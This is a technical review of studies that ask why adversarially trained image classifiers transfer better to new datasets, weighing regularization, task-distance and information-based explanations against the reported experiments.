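The two gradients describe how the loss on each image changes with the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how far the weights would move in response to the extra emphasis. Roughly speaking, a training image has a lot of influence on a test image if learning from the training image changes the network's prediction for the test image.

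The researchers retrained the last three blocks of a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, and found the most influential training image for each test image. This image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust model and 55.1% of the time for the standard model. The robust model's most influential images often looked more like the test images as well. For a test photograph of a blue car, the robust model's most influential image was a similar blue car, while the standard model's was a red truck.

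The robust model was also 3.8 points more accurate after transfer. Utrera and colleagues argue that this difference is too small to explain a gap of more than 23 points in matching labels. They conclude that the robust model has learned in a more human way, by comparing new images with similar examples.

The first part of that argument is reasonable, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Under certain conditions, as they note, the most influential training image is also the test image's nearest neighbour by a particular measure of similarity. The result then means that the robust network groups CIFAR-10 images by class more tightly. We would expect any good features for CIFAR-10 to do that, whatever made them good, so the finding doesn't explain why the robust network's features are better. It also covers only one target dataset, on which robust models do especially well.

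### A linear model in which adversarial training helps

In *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that, in a setting simple enough to analyse mathematically, adversarial training can improve what a model learns from its source tasks.

There are T source tasks and one target task, each with two classes labelled +1 and −1. An example from task t has the form

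x = y·μₜ + η, where μₜ = B aₜ

Here x is a list of p numbers, y is the label and η is random noise of similar size in every task. One class is centred on μₜ and the other on −μₜ, so a task is easy when μₜ is long compared with the noise. B is a matrix with r orthonormal columns, where r is much smaller than p. B is the same for every task, and only aₜ differs. So only r of the p possible directions carry information about the labels, and a model that finds these directions on the source tasks has much less to learn on the target.

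The learning procedure resembles fixed-feature transfer:

1. For each source task, find the vector β, of length at most 1, that gives the lowest average loss, where the loss on an example is −y⟨β, x⟩.
2. Collect the T vectors and use a singular value decomposition to find the r directions that best account for them. These directions are the learned representation.
3. Freeze the representation and fit a linear classifier on top of it for the target task.

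Adversarial training changes only the first step. Let m be the average of y·x over a task's n training examples, which is an estimate of μₜ. Ordinary training picks the vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as m. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of ε can raise the loss by ε‖β‖, so adversarial training instead minimises

−⟨β, m⟩ + ε‖β‖

If m is longer than ε, the answer is the same as before. If m is shorter than ε, the best choice is β = 0, and the task no longer affects the answer.

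Dropping tasks can help because ordinary training gives every task a vector of length 1. In a hard task, a large part of that vector may be noise, but it counts as much in step 2 as the vector from an easy task. With a suitable ε, adversarial training discards the hard tasks and learns the representation from the easy ones. The model becomes useless on the discarded tasks, but its representation improves, much as a robust ImageNet model can lose accuracy on ImageNet and still transfer better.

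The theorem assumes that the source tasks fall into an easy and a hard group, that the easy group makes up a fixed share of all tasks and covers all r directions, and that ε falls between the signal strengths of the two groups. Let κ be the signal strength of the easy tasks, which has to grow as the number of tasks grows, while that of the hard tasks stays about constant. Let c be the signal strength of the target task and n′ its number of training examples. If there is enough source data, then with high probability the target loss exceeds the best achievable loss by no more than a constant times

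- c√((r + log n)/n′) + √(r²p/(nT)) with ordinary training
- c√((r + log n)/n′) + (1/κ)·√(r²p/(nT)) with adversarial training

The first term is the error from having few target examples, and is the same for both training methods. The second is the error in the representation, and adversarial training divides it by κ. The theorem compares upper limits on the error, so adversarial training has the better guarantee but may not always have the lower error.

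The assumption about easy and hard tasks is essential. If all the source tasks have the same signal strength, a given ε either keeps all of them or discards all of them, and Deng and colleagues show that adversarial training then has no advantage unless the data have some other special structure, such as sparsity. An ℓ∞ budget penalises the sum of the absolute values in β, which pushes small entries to zero. If only about s of the p entries in each μₜ matter, adversarial training replaces √p in the representation error with s, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is an improvement when s² is much smaller than p.

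Deng and colleagues trained networks on a tenth of ImageNet and transferred them to CIFAR with fixed features. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1 raised accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 62.6% on CIFAR-100. They then used a standard ResNet-18, trained on the same tenth, to predict labels for the rest of ImageNet, and trained new source models on the full dataset. This helped both the standard and the adversarially trained models, and adversarial training still added 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100.

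The experiments confirm that the gain exists, but they don't test the proposed cause. Testing it would require measuring whether some ImageNet classes have a much stronger signal than others, and whether adversarial training learns its features mainly from those classes. The experiments also differ from the theorem's setting, since ImageNet is a single task with 1,000 classes and a deep network isn't linear. Still, the theorem is the only one of these proposals that identifies a mechanism and derives better transfer from it. The mechanism has little to do with human perception, because adversarial training in the linear model is a penalty on the size of the weights, a form of regularization. The theorem also doesn't explain why the gain varies so much between targets. The improvement in the representation error is the same for every target task that shares the representation, but in the twelve-dataset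 comparison CIFAR-100 gained 21 points with fixed features and Pets gained almost nothing.

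## The view that regularization, not robustness, is the cause

Regularization is anything in training that limits how freely a network can fit its data. The penalty on large weights in Deng and colleagues' linear model is one example, and many other kinds do not involve attacks. Perhaps robust models transfer well because adversarial training regularizes them, and their robustness is a by-product.

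Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) claim in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer. A counterexample in each direction would establish this. They also claim that regularization is the more fundamental explanation of why robust models transfer well. This second claim needs much more evidence because it is about what happens in real networks.

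### A toy example

Xu and colleagues begin with a case simple enough to solve by hand. Inputs are lists of m numbers, but all the data lie on a thin surface within that space, like a sheet of paper in a room. The source and target tasks have the same inputs and differ only in the correct outputs, y_S(x) and y_T(x). A model f learns the source task and then faces the target task with no retraining. Its loss on each task is the average distance between its output and the correct one:

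ℓ_S(f) = average of ‖f(x) − y_S(x)‖

ℓ_T(f) = average of ‖f(x) − y_T(x)‖

Both averages cover only points on the sheet, but an attacker can move x by up to ε in any direction, including off the sheet. The adversarial loss is the highest loss the attacker can cause with such a move.

Changing the model's outputs only at points off the sheet leaves the source and target losses exactly the same, because no data lie there, but it can make the adversarial loss arbitrarily large. Undoing the change makes the model much more robust without affecting transfer, so greater robustness is not sufficient for better transfer. Robustness is not necessary for good transfer either, because a model can have a low target loss while its outputs just off the sheet are wildly wrong.

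This reasoning is valid, but it only shows what is possible. The function in the example can behave one way on the sheet and completely differently a tiny distance away. Real networks are more constrained, and adversarial training clearly changes how they handle ordinary photographs: ResNet-50 loses 13 points on ImageNet at ε = 3. So robustness and transfer could still be closely linked in practice.

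The same example shows why regularization might matter. Suppose training limits the average size of the model's output to c. The best source model under this limit is a shrunken copy of the correct answer, f = y_S · min(1, c/‖y_S‖). Xu and colleagues prove that lowering c never increases the difference ℓ_T − ℓ_S. Once the limit takes effect, lowering c moves f directly away from y_S, and the source loss rises by exactly the distance f moves. The target loss can't rise by more than that distance, so the difference can't grow.

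The proof also reveals a weakness in the measure, since the source loss rises as fast as it possibly can. Suppose the correct output is always (10, 0) on the source task and (12, 5) on the target task:

| Limit c | Model output | Source loss | Target loss | Target minus source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (10, 0) | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 7 | (7, 0) | 3 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | (4, 0) | 6 | 9.4 | 3.4 |

The difference improves at every step while the model gets worse at both tasks. For a target output of (4, 0), the same shrinking would reduce the target loss to zero. So whether regularization helps on a target task depends on the task.

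### The general bound

The general version of the theory includes retraining. It splits the network into a feature extractor f and a final layer g. Let g_S be the final layer learned on the source task. The relative transferability loss is

τ = [min over g of ℓ_T(g∘f)] − ℓ_S(g_S∘f)

This is the target loss with the best possible new final layer, minus the source loss. Xu and colleagues compare it with a distance between the two tasks, which depends on F, the class of feature extractors that the training method can produce:

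d_F(S, T) = max over f in F of | min over g of ℓ_S(g∘f) − min over g of ℓ_T(g∘f) |

In words, take a feature extractor, fit the best final layer for each task and note the gap between the two losses. The distance is the largest gap for any extractor in the class. (Strictly, the minima and maxima are infima and suprema.) Their main theorem is that

τ ≤ d_F(S, T), or equivalently: target loss ≤ source loss + d_F(S, T)

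The proof is that the final layer learned on the source can't outperform the best possible one, so τ is at most the gap for the extractor that training produced. That gap can't exceed the largest gap in the class.

Stronger regularization rules out some feature extractors, leaving a smaller class. The largest gap in this smaller class can't be greater than the largest gap in the full class, so the bound falls or stays the same. A similar bound holds when the number of training images is finite, with extra terms that also shrink as the class shrinks.

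A smaller upper bound on the relative loss does not guarantee a more accurate model on the target. In the extreme case, the function class contains only one feature extractor, which outputs zero for every image. If both tasks have ten equally common labels, the best final layer gives each label a probability of 10%, and the cross-entropy loss is about 2.3 on both tasks. The distance is then zero, the best possible value, but the model is useless. A low target loss requires both a small distance and a low source loss, and regularization can raise the source loss, a trade-off that Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

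They also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for any source task there is some target task where the two sides are equal. But the target task in their proof assigns labels at random, regardless of the image. No features could help with such a task, so we learn little from the proof about how close the bound is for a real dataset.

Another problem arises when regularization only makes the features smaller. If every feature shrinks to a tenth of its size, a final layer with weights ten times larger gives the same predictions. So limiting feature size doesn't change the distance if the final layer's weights can be any size. Smaller features may still make a difference in practice, because the new layer is trained with a fixed learning rate and a penalty on large weights, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

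### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Xu and colleagues connect the theory to robust models using a 2020 result by Kevin Roth and colleagues about the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each pixel. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions within which the output is a linear function of the pixels. If every perturbation of size ε keeps the image in the same region, the largest output change an attacker can cause is ε times the most that the Jacobian can stretch a perturbation of size 1. Penalising that change is then the same as penalising the Jacobian. Xu and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, a stronger penalty leaves a strictly smaller class of feature extractors.

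The equivalence is only approximate for real robust models. Linear regions in a deep network can be very small, and adding layers can only divide them further, although the paper states the opposite. Xu and colleagues point out, however, that Roth's group found an approximate match for much larger perturbations. The objective also differs slightly from that of standard adversarial training, because it adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the unaltered image instead of minimising the loss on the perturbed image.

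### Regularizing without attacks

Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet and transferred them to CIFAR-10, and trained others on CIFAR-10 and transferred them to SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. They kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only a new final layer, for 40 passes through the target data. They chose CIFAR-10 as the target for the ImageNet models because Salman and colleagues had found the strongest positive relationship between robustness and transfer on the CIFAR datasets.

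They measured robustness as accuracy on source images under a 20-step attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Spread evenly, that shifts each value of a CIFAR-10 image by about one brightness level out of 255, and each value of an ImageNet photograph by less than a fifth of a level. They then varied one aspect of the source training at a time:

| Change to source training | Relative transfer accuracy | Source accuracy under attack |
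|---|---|---|
| Larger weights in the last layer | Rises | Falls |
| Penalty on the features' Jacobian | Rises | Falls sharply when the penalty is strong |
| Weight decay on the feature extractor | Rises | Falls sharply when the decay is strong |
| Adding Gaussian noise to images | Rises | Rises with a little noise, falls with more |
| Posterizing (fewer brightness levels) | Rises | Rises with slight posterizing, falls with more |
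| Shrinking images and enlarging them again | Rises | Falls |
| Blurring images | Rises | Falls |
| Rotating or shifting images | No clear trend | No clear trend |

The most striking contrast between robustness and transfer comes from the last-layer experiments, where the correlation between robustness and relative transfer accuracy was about −0.9. Xu and colleagues controlled the norm of the last layer, both by varying a penalty on its weights and by fixing the norm directly. A last layer with a larger norm needs smaller features to produce the same output, which in their view regularizes the feature extractor, but it also makes the whole network more sensitive to attacks. However, the theorem is least helpful for these experiments, because a new final layer can undo a change in feature size.

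The results for noise, rotation and shifting match a prediction from the theory. Xu and colleagues describe an augmentation (a random alteration of the training images) as multiplying the image by a matrix W and adding a vector b. They show that small alterations act as a regularizer if W and b are independent and the alterations cancel out on average (W has mean identity and b has mean zero). Training then penalizes features that change quickly with the pixels. Gaussian noise meets these conditions. Rotations by a fixed angle and shifts by a fixed distance in one direction do not, and neither had an obvious effect on transfer.

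Rescaling and blurring fit the theory less well. In the slides for their conference talk, Xu and colleagues list both as forms of regularization, but blurring always smooths the image, so its effects, like those of a fixed rotation, don't cancel out on average. The theory's conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so this doesn't contradict it, but the theory doesn't predict the improvement either. The paper's more specific reason to expect one is that CIFAR-10 images have much less detail than ImageNet photographs, so training on less detailed images should help. This explanation is based on resolution and could be true whether or not regularization matters in general.

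Two other networks, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a wide ResNet-50 for ImageNet, showed similar trends. However, some of these runs failed to converge, and the Jacobian penalty needed too much memory for the larger network. A stronger set of attacks also gave similar results.

However, accuracy under attack is a flawed measure of robustness because it can't be high if a network's ordinary accuracy is low. Suppose one network scores 90% normally and 65% under attack, while another scores 60% and 58%. The attack barely affects the second network, but this measure ranks it as less robust. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop in this measure with strong Jacobian penalties and weight decay to lower source accuracy, so these results don't show that the regularized networks became more sensitive to small perturbations.

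### The problem with relative transfer accuracy

The measure of transfer raises a bigger concern. Xu and colleagues define relative transfer accuracy as

(target accuracy − source accuracy) − (the same difference for the standard model)

Suppose a standard model scores 70% on the source, a regularized model scores 60%, and both score 80% on the target. The regularized model is no better on the target, but its relative transfer accuracy is (80 − 60) − (80 − 70) = +10 points because it is 10 points worse on the source. If its target accuracy fell to 75%, its relative transfer accuracy would still be +5 points.

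On Caltech-256, the robust network would do better on this measure in all six pairs of robust and standard networks that Salman and colleagues trained, although the standard network was more accurate in every pair.

Xu and colleagues subtract source accuracy to reduce its influence on the comparison, which makes sense if the question is whether a model transfers better than its source accuracy would suggest. But subtraction assumes that each point lost on the source should lower target accuracy by a full point. Among the standard networks in the same six pairs, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy is associated with only about 0.12 points more on CIFAR-10. A network that lost 10 points on ImageNet and followed this trend would lose 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, giving it a relative transfer accuracy of +8.8. The 0.12 slope comes from full-network transfer and may be steeper with fixed features,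 but the subtraction is only right if the slope is 1. If it is lower, almost anything that reduces source accuracy will appear to improve transfer.

The absolute accuracies in the paper's appendices are more useful for choosing a model. Xu and colleagues plot target accuracy there against both robustness and the strength of each regularizer. They report that most of the regularizers and augmentations can improve on the standard model, and that some sometimes beat the adversarially trained one. Target accuracy drops in other cases, for example when a strong Jacobian penalty lowers source accuracy too much.

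This supports part of the argument. A network can transfer better than a standard model without adversarial training, so robustness isn't necessary for an improvement. But a result that holds only "sometimes" is weak evidence that regularization is the real cause of the gain. If regularization were the whole explanation, a well-chosen regularizer should regularly match adversarial training. The comparison also favours the regularizers, because each one has several strengths, while the plots show only one adversarially trained model for each source task. A model trained with a different perturbation budget might have transferred better.

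The results for very small budgets are equally ambiguous. On most of Salman and colleagues' twelve datasets, the best robust model with fixed features was trained with an ε of 0.05 or less, which suggests that transfer doesn't require much robustness. But adversarial training with such a small budget also regularizes the model very weakly.

### Random noise and adversarial perturbations

Utrera and colleagues tested more directly whether perturbations have to be adversarial to improve transfer. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with three others trained on perturbed ImageNet photographs, all with a stated ℓ2 limit of 3. They used random Gaussian noise for the first, a single attack step for the second, and twenty attack steps for the third. They then retrained the last three blocks of each network on their six target datasets.

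| Perturbation in ImageNet training | ImageNet accuracy | Change from standard (points) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 76.13% | – | Baseline |
| Gaussian noise | 74.02% | −2.1 | Better than standard |
| One attack step | 60.29% | −15.8 | Better than noise |
| Twenty attack steps | 57.90% | −18.2 | Slightly better than one step |

This order held on all six datasets. The twenty-step network beat the standard one by 1.5 to 11.2 points when each had 3,200 target images to learn from. The paper inconsistently describes the attacks' advantage over noise as both significant and slight.

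Noise regularizes a network, but adversarial perturbations of the same size help more. This suggests that something about being adversarial matters, which would be evidence against Xu and colleagues, but the inference depends on how "the same size" is defined.

The noise may not have been the same size. According to the appendix, the noise for each pixel came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet input, such noise would have an ℓ2 length of about 388, which is 129 times the stated limit. The paper doesn't describe a step that scales the noise down, which would have shortened nearly every draw to a length of 3. It seems more likely that there was such a step, because a network trained on photographs with that much noise would probably have lost far more than 2 points on ordinary ones.

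Even at the same length, noise and attacks don't regularize equally. Suppose that near an image x the network's output h is roughly linear, with gradient v, and that the loss is the squared error r², where r = h(x) − y. With p pixel values and a perturbation of length ε, the loss in training becomes

- r² + 2ε|r|‖v‖ + ε²‖v‖² for the worst perturbation
- r² + (ε²/p)‖v‖² for a random one, on average

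Both penalize the gradient, but for noise the middle term is missing and the ε² term is p times smaller. With p = 150,528, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Consistent with this, noise lowers ImageNet accuracy by 2 points, while the attacks lower it by 16 to 18. So training on adversarial perturbations may improve transfer more than training on noise just because it regularizes much more strongly. The experiment shows that the direction of a perturbation matters at a given length, but not whether robustness or the strength of the regularization is responsible.

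The networks also came from different training runs. Utrera and colleagues downloaded the standard and twenty-step networks from a public collection but trained the noise and one-step networks themselves. Differences in training can affect transfer, as they did for Kornblith and colleagues, so they could explain some of the gain attributed to noise. Retraining three blocks should weaken this effect.

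The small gap between one step and twenty makes one-step training a practical choice, since it takes about a tenth of the computation. It also gives some support to the regularization view. In the one-step network, the attack started from the original photograph and took a single step of length 6, which the limit cut back to 3. The resulting perturbation would be the worst one allowed if the loss were linear, so training on it is close to a penalty on the gradient, and this kind of penalty apparently provides most of the benefit. But extra steps usually add only a little robustness too, as Utrera and colleagues note. They don't report how well these networks withstand attacks, so the one-step network may have been almost as robust as the twenty-step one.

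### Can the two causes be separated?

A penalty on the Jacobian can't regularize a network without also making it more robust. Xu and colleagues used a penalty from *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), in which Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida found that it made networks more resistant to both random noise and attacks. Adding it to adversarial training improved robustness further.

Later theory links regularization and robustness even more closely. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) treats the Jacobian penalty as a substitute for adversarial training and shows that it can improve accuracy on both clean and attacked images. As the penalty grows, clean accuracy soon levels off while accuracy under attack keeps rising. A network with a small Jacobian is both regularized and robust because its output changes little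 when the pixels change. To that extent, it may not be meaningful to ask which of the two improves transfer.

Asking whether regularization or robustness improves transfer still makes sense when one can change without the other. Blurring and rescaling improved relative transfer to CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy under attack, but they also changed the amount of detail in the network's input images. A cleaner test would train networks with and without adversarial examples to the same ImageNet accuracy and Jacobian size, then compare their absolute accuracy on many target datasets. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Utrera and colleagues ran that comparison.

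Testing on more target datasets would matter as much as using better controls. The theoretical bound depends on the target task as well as on the class of feature extractors, so regularization could help a lot on one dataset and not at all on another. But Xu and colleagues tested only one target for each source, and with ImageNet as the source, they picked a target dataset where robust models were already known to do especially well.

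## The view that the gain depends on distance from the source task

Robust models might help on some tasks and hurt on others, depending on how closely the new task resembles the source task. In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Maggipinto and colleagues (2020) argue that adversarial training leaves a network with less information specific to its source task but keeps other information about the image usable. If so, standard models should transfer better to tasks close to ImageNet, and robust models to distant ones.

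### Fisher information and sensitivity

The theory uses Fisher information, which measures how quickly a probability distribution changes when something it depends on changes. Here the distribution is over a network's features z, given the pixels x. If a small change to an image shifts the features a lot, the features carry a lot of Fisher information about the image.

For each image, these sensitivities form a matrix S. Its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the sensitivity in the direction in which the features change fastest. Terzi and colleagues show that for a small perturbation δ of length ε,

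max over δ of KL( p(z | x + δ) ‖ p(z | x) ) ≈ (ε²/2) · λ₁

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. So the worst-case change grows with the square of ε, and training that penalises this change also penalises λ₁.

The simplest example is a two-class model in which the first class has probability p = sigmoid(w·x), so λ₁ = p(1−p)‖w‖². With p = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 2, λ₁ is 1, and the worst perturbation of length 0.1 changes the output by a divergence of about 0.005. Halving the weights would cut this divergence to a quarter. In real networks, λ₁ is less closely tied to the size of the weights. Terzi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the size of the weights only for ε above 1.

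### Why the images can still be reconstructed

Researchers can reconstruct images from robust features, which seems odd if those features carry less information. The reconstruction starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the network's features match those of the original image. This works fairly well even for images unlike the training data.

The answer relies on a distinction from *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) between the information in the features and the effective information, which is what remains when the weights are slightly noisy, as they are during training. Suppose a feature equals 0.001 times a pixel's brightness. The feature is invertible, since anyone who knows the exact weights can multiply it by 1,000 to recover the brightness. But if noise in the weights shifts the feature by 0.1, brightness levels less than 100 apart become hard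 to distinguish, so the feature carries little effective information.

This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that robust models keep more information than standard ones. Terzi and colleagues note that a powerful enough decoder might be able to reconstruct the image from any layer of any network. Robust networks may just be smooth enough for a simple search to succeed. In their tests on CIFAR-10, reconstruction worked best at an intermediate ε. With a smaller ε the search failed, and with a larger one details began to disappear.

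### From theory to transfer

The steps of the argument closer to transfer have weaker support. The formula for λ₁ is a standard approximation for small perturbations, but an ε of 3 may not be small enough. Like the link to the Jacobian penalty, the formula also fits training with an added penalty better than it fits standard adversarial training. The next step, from lower Fisher information to lower effective information, further assumes that only a narrow range of images could have produced any given set of features. Terzi and colleagues measured but did not prove that adversarial training reduces the information stored in the weights.

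The final step is an analogy. A network whose weights depend less on the details of its training set should change less if that set changes slightly, and Terzi and colleagues take this as an intuition for why it transfers better to a new task. But replacing ImageNet with house numbers isn't a slight change. They also prove nothing about whether a linear layer can use the remaining information, which is what matters when the features are fixed.

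Xu and colleagues provide a more direct route to the same prediction, although they don't present it that way. They show that their distance between tasks is at most L·W, where L limits how fast the loss can change as an example changes, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two tasks' data. Together with their main theorem, this gives

target loss ≤ source loss + L·W

Adversarial training should lower L but raise the source loss. Suppose a standard model has a source loss of 1.0 and an L of 0.5, while a robust model has 1.5 and 0.25. The upper bound is then smaller for the standard model when W is below 2 and for the robust model when W is above 2. These are only upper bounds, so the actual losses may not cross at all.

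### Gains and losses from ImageNet

Terzi and colleagues tested the prediction with a standard ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained at ε = 3 in the ℓ2 norm. They retrained only the final linear layer and the normalisation just before it.

| Target | Standard | Robust | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.46% | 76.90% | +26.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.48% | 77.94% | +13.5 |
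| CIFAR-10 | 84.72% | 93.78% | +9.1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 93.91% | 98.03% | +4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.38% | 90.09% | +3.7 |
| Flowers | 95.48% | 93.15% | −2.3 |
| Aircraft | 36.72% | 33.81% | −2.9 |
| Cars | 50.12% | 40.47% | −9.7 |
| Indoor (scenes) | 72.84% | 63.06% | −9.8 |
| Birds | 53.58% | 35.91% | −17.7 |
| Dogs | 88.39% | 66.25% | −22.1 |

The robust model does better on the first five datasets, which Terzi and colleagues describe as quite different from ImageNet, and worse on the other six, which they describe as very similar to it.

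Two earlier results make this split less clear-cut. The standard model is again weak on CIFAR, and the robust model would lead the standard model from Kornblith and colleagues by only about 2 points on each CIFAR dataset. The losses come from a single, fairly large budget, and Salman and colleagues found no such losses with fixed features when they chose the best budget for each dataset.

### Measuring the distance

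To rank the datasets, Terzi and colleagues used a measure from Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*. It is based on the earth mover's distance, a form of Wasserstein distance, and works like this:

1. Run the images from both datasets through a pretrained network and record the features from its second-to-last layer.
2. Average the features within each class, and weight each class by its share of the images in its dataset.
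3. Treat the source classes as piles of earth and the target classes as holes, and find the cheapest way to fill the holes. Moving a share f of the earth over a distance d costs f·d.

Suppose the features are single numbers, with two equally large source classes at 0 and 10 and two equally large target classes at 1 and 12. The shortest way to turn the source distribution into the target moves half the weight by 1 and half by 2, so the earth mover's distance D is 1.5. Cui and colleagues convert D to a similarity score, exp(−0.01·D).

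Terzi and colleagues used this measure only to order the datasets. They report that the robust model's advantage correlates well with distance when the source is ImageNet or either CIFAR dataset.

Similarity scores published separately support this for the six datasets on which the robust model lost. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (Li, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) lists scores from Cui and colleagues for five of them: 0.619 for Dogs, 0.563 for Birds, 0.560 for Cars, 0.556 for Aircraft and 0.525 for Flowers. The robust model's losses on these five fall in the same order, from 22.1 points on Dogs to 2.3 on Flowers. Li and colleagues also computed their own scores with an ImageNet network, and these include the sixth dataset, Indoor, which falls between Birds and Cars. Their ranking matches the order of the losses except that Aircraft and Flowers swap places.

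This is better evidence than a ranking made after seeing the results, but the two nearest datasets overlap with ImageNet. Stanford Dogs consists of ImageNet photographs with ImageNet's labels, and the Birds dataset shares some images with ImageNet. The standard model had therefore already trained on many of the Dogs pictures. A robust model that is worse on ImageNet will naturally be worse on them too, so the accuracy view explains this loss just as well.

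The match also depends on measuring losses in percentage points. On Flowers, where both models score above 90%, the robust model makes about 50% more errors than the standard one, while on Aircraft it makes only 5% more. If we use log odds, as Kornblith and colleagues did, the loss is larger on Flowers than on Cars or Aircraft, even though Flowers is the most distant of the five datasets that Cui and colleagues scored.

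### Is CIFAR near ImageNet or far from it?

The biggest problem for the distance account is that researchers disagree about whether CIFAR is close to ImageNet. Terzi and colleagues count it as far, which fits the robust model's gains there. Utrera and colleagues call it close because their models did better on CIFAR, with fewer retrained blocks and a smaller budget, than on their other targets. They consider images of house numbers and Japanese characters the most distinct from ImageNet, and robustness helped most on these. But if researchers judge distance by how well models transfer, they can't use it to explain transfer.

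Some classifications that don't depend on this dispute also put CIFAR near ImageNet. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a benchmark of 19 datasets in three groups, with CIFAR in the "natural" group, the one most similar to ImageNet. *Leveraging Normalization Layer in Adapters With Progressive Learning and Adaptive Distillation* (2023), which is about learning from a few labelled images and has nothing to do with robustness, gives earth mover's similarity scores for six of the targets in the ImageNet experiment:

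| Target | Similarity to ImageNet | Change with robust model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.875 | +13.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | +9.1 |
| Aircraft | 0.860 | −2.9 |
| Birds | 0.856 | −17.7 |
| MNIST | 0.838 | +4.1 |
| Flowers | 0.835 | −2.3 |

The nearest dataset has the largest gain, and the rank correlation between distance and gain is about −0.5. If distance decided the result, the changes would rise from top to bottom. Six datasets are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they don't support a positive one. The scores also put Aircraft nearer to ImageNet than Birds is, the reverse of the order from Cui and colleagues, so the measured distance depends on how it is calculated. One difference is that the 2023 scores use only some of each dataset's classes.

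Earlier results from very small training sets fit the distance account better. *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification* (Ramalho, Sousbie and Peluchetti, 2019) compared seven pretrained networks, two of them robust, using between 1 and 20 labelled images per class. The robust networks did better on digits, handwritten characters and textures. Networks trained without attacks did best on birds, cars and flowers, and also on CIFAR. However, some of those networks were much larger or were trained on far more images, so the CIFAR result doesn't isolate the effect of robust training.

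These findings may be compatible because CIFAR's photographs resemble ImageNet's in subject, showing ordinary animals and vehicles, but contain much less detail, at only 32 pixels wide. In the ImageNet experiment, every target on which the robust model gained has images of about this size. Every target on which it lost has larger photographs, and most of those targets require fine distinctions between similar classes. Salman and colleagues' explanation, based on fineness of detail, therefore fits the results at least as well as one based on distance.

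### CIFAR as the source task

The experiments with CIFAR as the source are a better test, because all the images are 28 or 32 pixels wide. Terzi and colleagues again froze the networks, this time using an ε of 1 for the robust ones. As a very close target, they used only the ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Source | Target | Standard | Robust | Change (points) |
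|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (ImageNet part) | 84% | 80% | −4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 35.76% | 44.92% | +9.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 67.15% | 76.89% | +9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 36.67% | 58.34% | +21.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 64.17% | 88.11% | +23.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.18% | 74.47% | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 76.10% | 84.85% | +8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 55.60% | 70.61% | +15.0 |
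| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 79.46% | 94.96% | +15.5 |

The standard model does better when the target shows similar objects in similar categories, and the robust model does much better on digits. Image size can't explain this, so these results are the strongest evidence that some kind of distance matters. But much of the gain may come from badly scaled signals inside the frozen network. With CIFAR-10 as the source, the robust model's lead on MNIST falls from 23.9 points to 0.2 if the normalisation layers throughout the network are retrained too.

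The robust model gains 9.2 points when transferring from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 but loses 5.7 in the other direction. Terzi and colleagues conclude that the distance between the tasks is asymmetric. But the earth mover's distance is the same in both directions if the features come from the same network, so it can't explain the difference. The distance that Xu and colleagues define is also symmetric for a given class of feature extractors.

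The original idea about information explains the asymmetry better than distance does. A network trained on ten broad classes can ignore many differences needed to tell a hundred classes apart, and adversarial training may leave more of those differences usable, whereas a network trained on a hundred classes has already learned most of what it needs for ten. The gain may depend on whether the source task requires the distinctions that the target task needs, which no single distance between datasets measures.

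### Separating distance from difficulty

Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*, show how to measure a target dataset's distance and difficulty separately. They measured similarity to ImageNet with the earth mover's distance. For difficulty, they trained a network on a fifth of the target dataset and tested how well it could tell apart five classes from the rest, given five examples of each. Because this network had never seen ImageNet, its accuracy doesn't depend on how close the two datasets are.

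The datasets rank very differently by distance from ImageNet than by difficulty. Birds and Cars are near ImageNet but hard. Satellite images and photographs of diseased crops are far from it but easy, while skin lesions and chest X-rays are both far from it and hard. Oh and colleagues used the eight datasets to compare supervised with self-supervised pretraining, not robust with standard models, but the datasets would suit that comparison well too. If distance is what matters, robust models should do better than standard ones on chest X-rays as well as on satellite images. If they did better only on the easy distant tasks, difficulty would be the better explanation.

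## Perturbation budget and image detail: when robust features help or hurt

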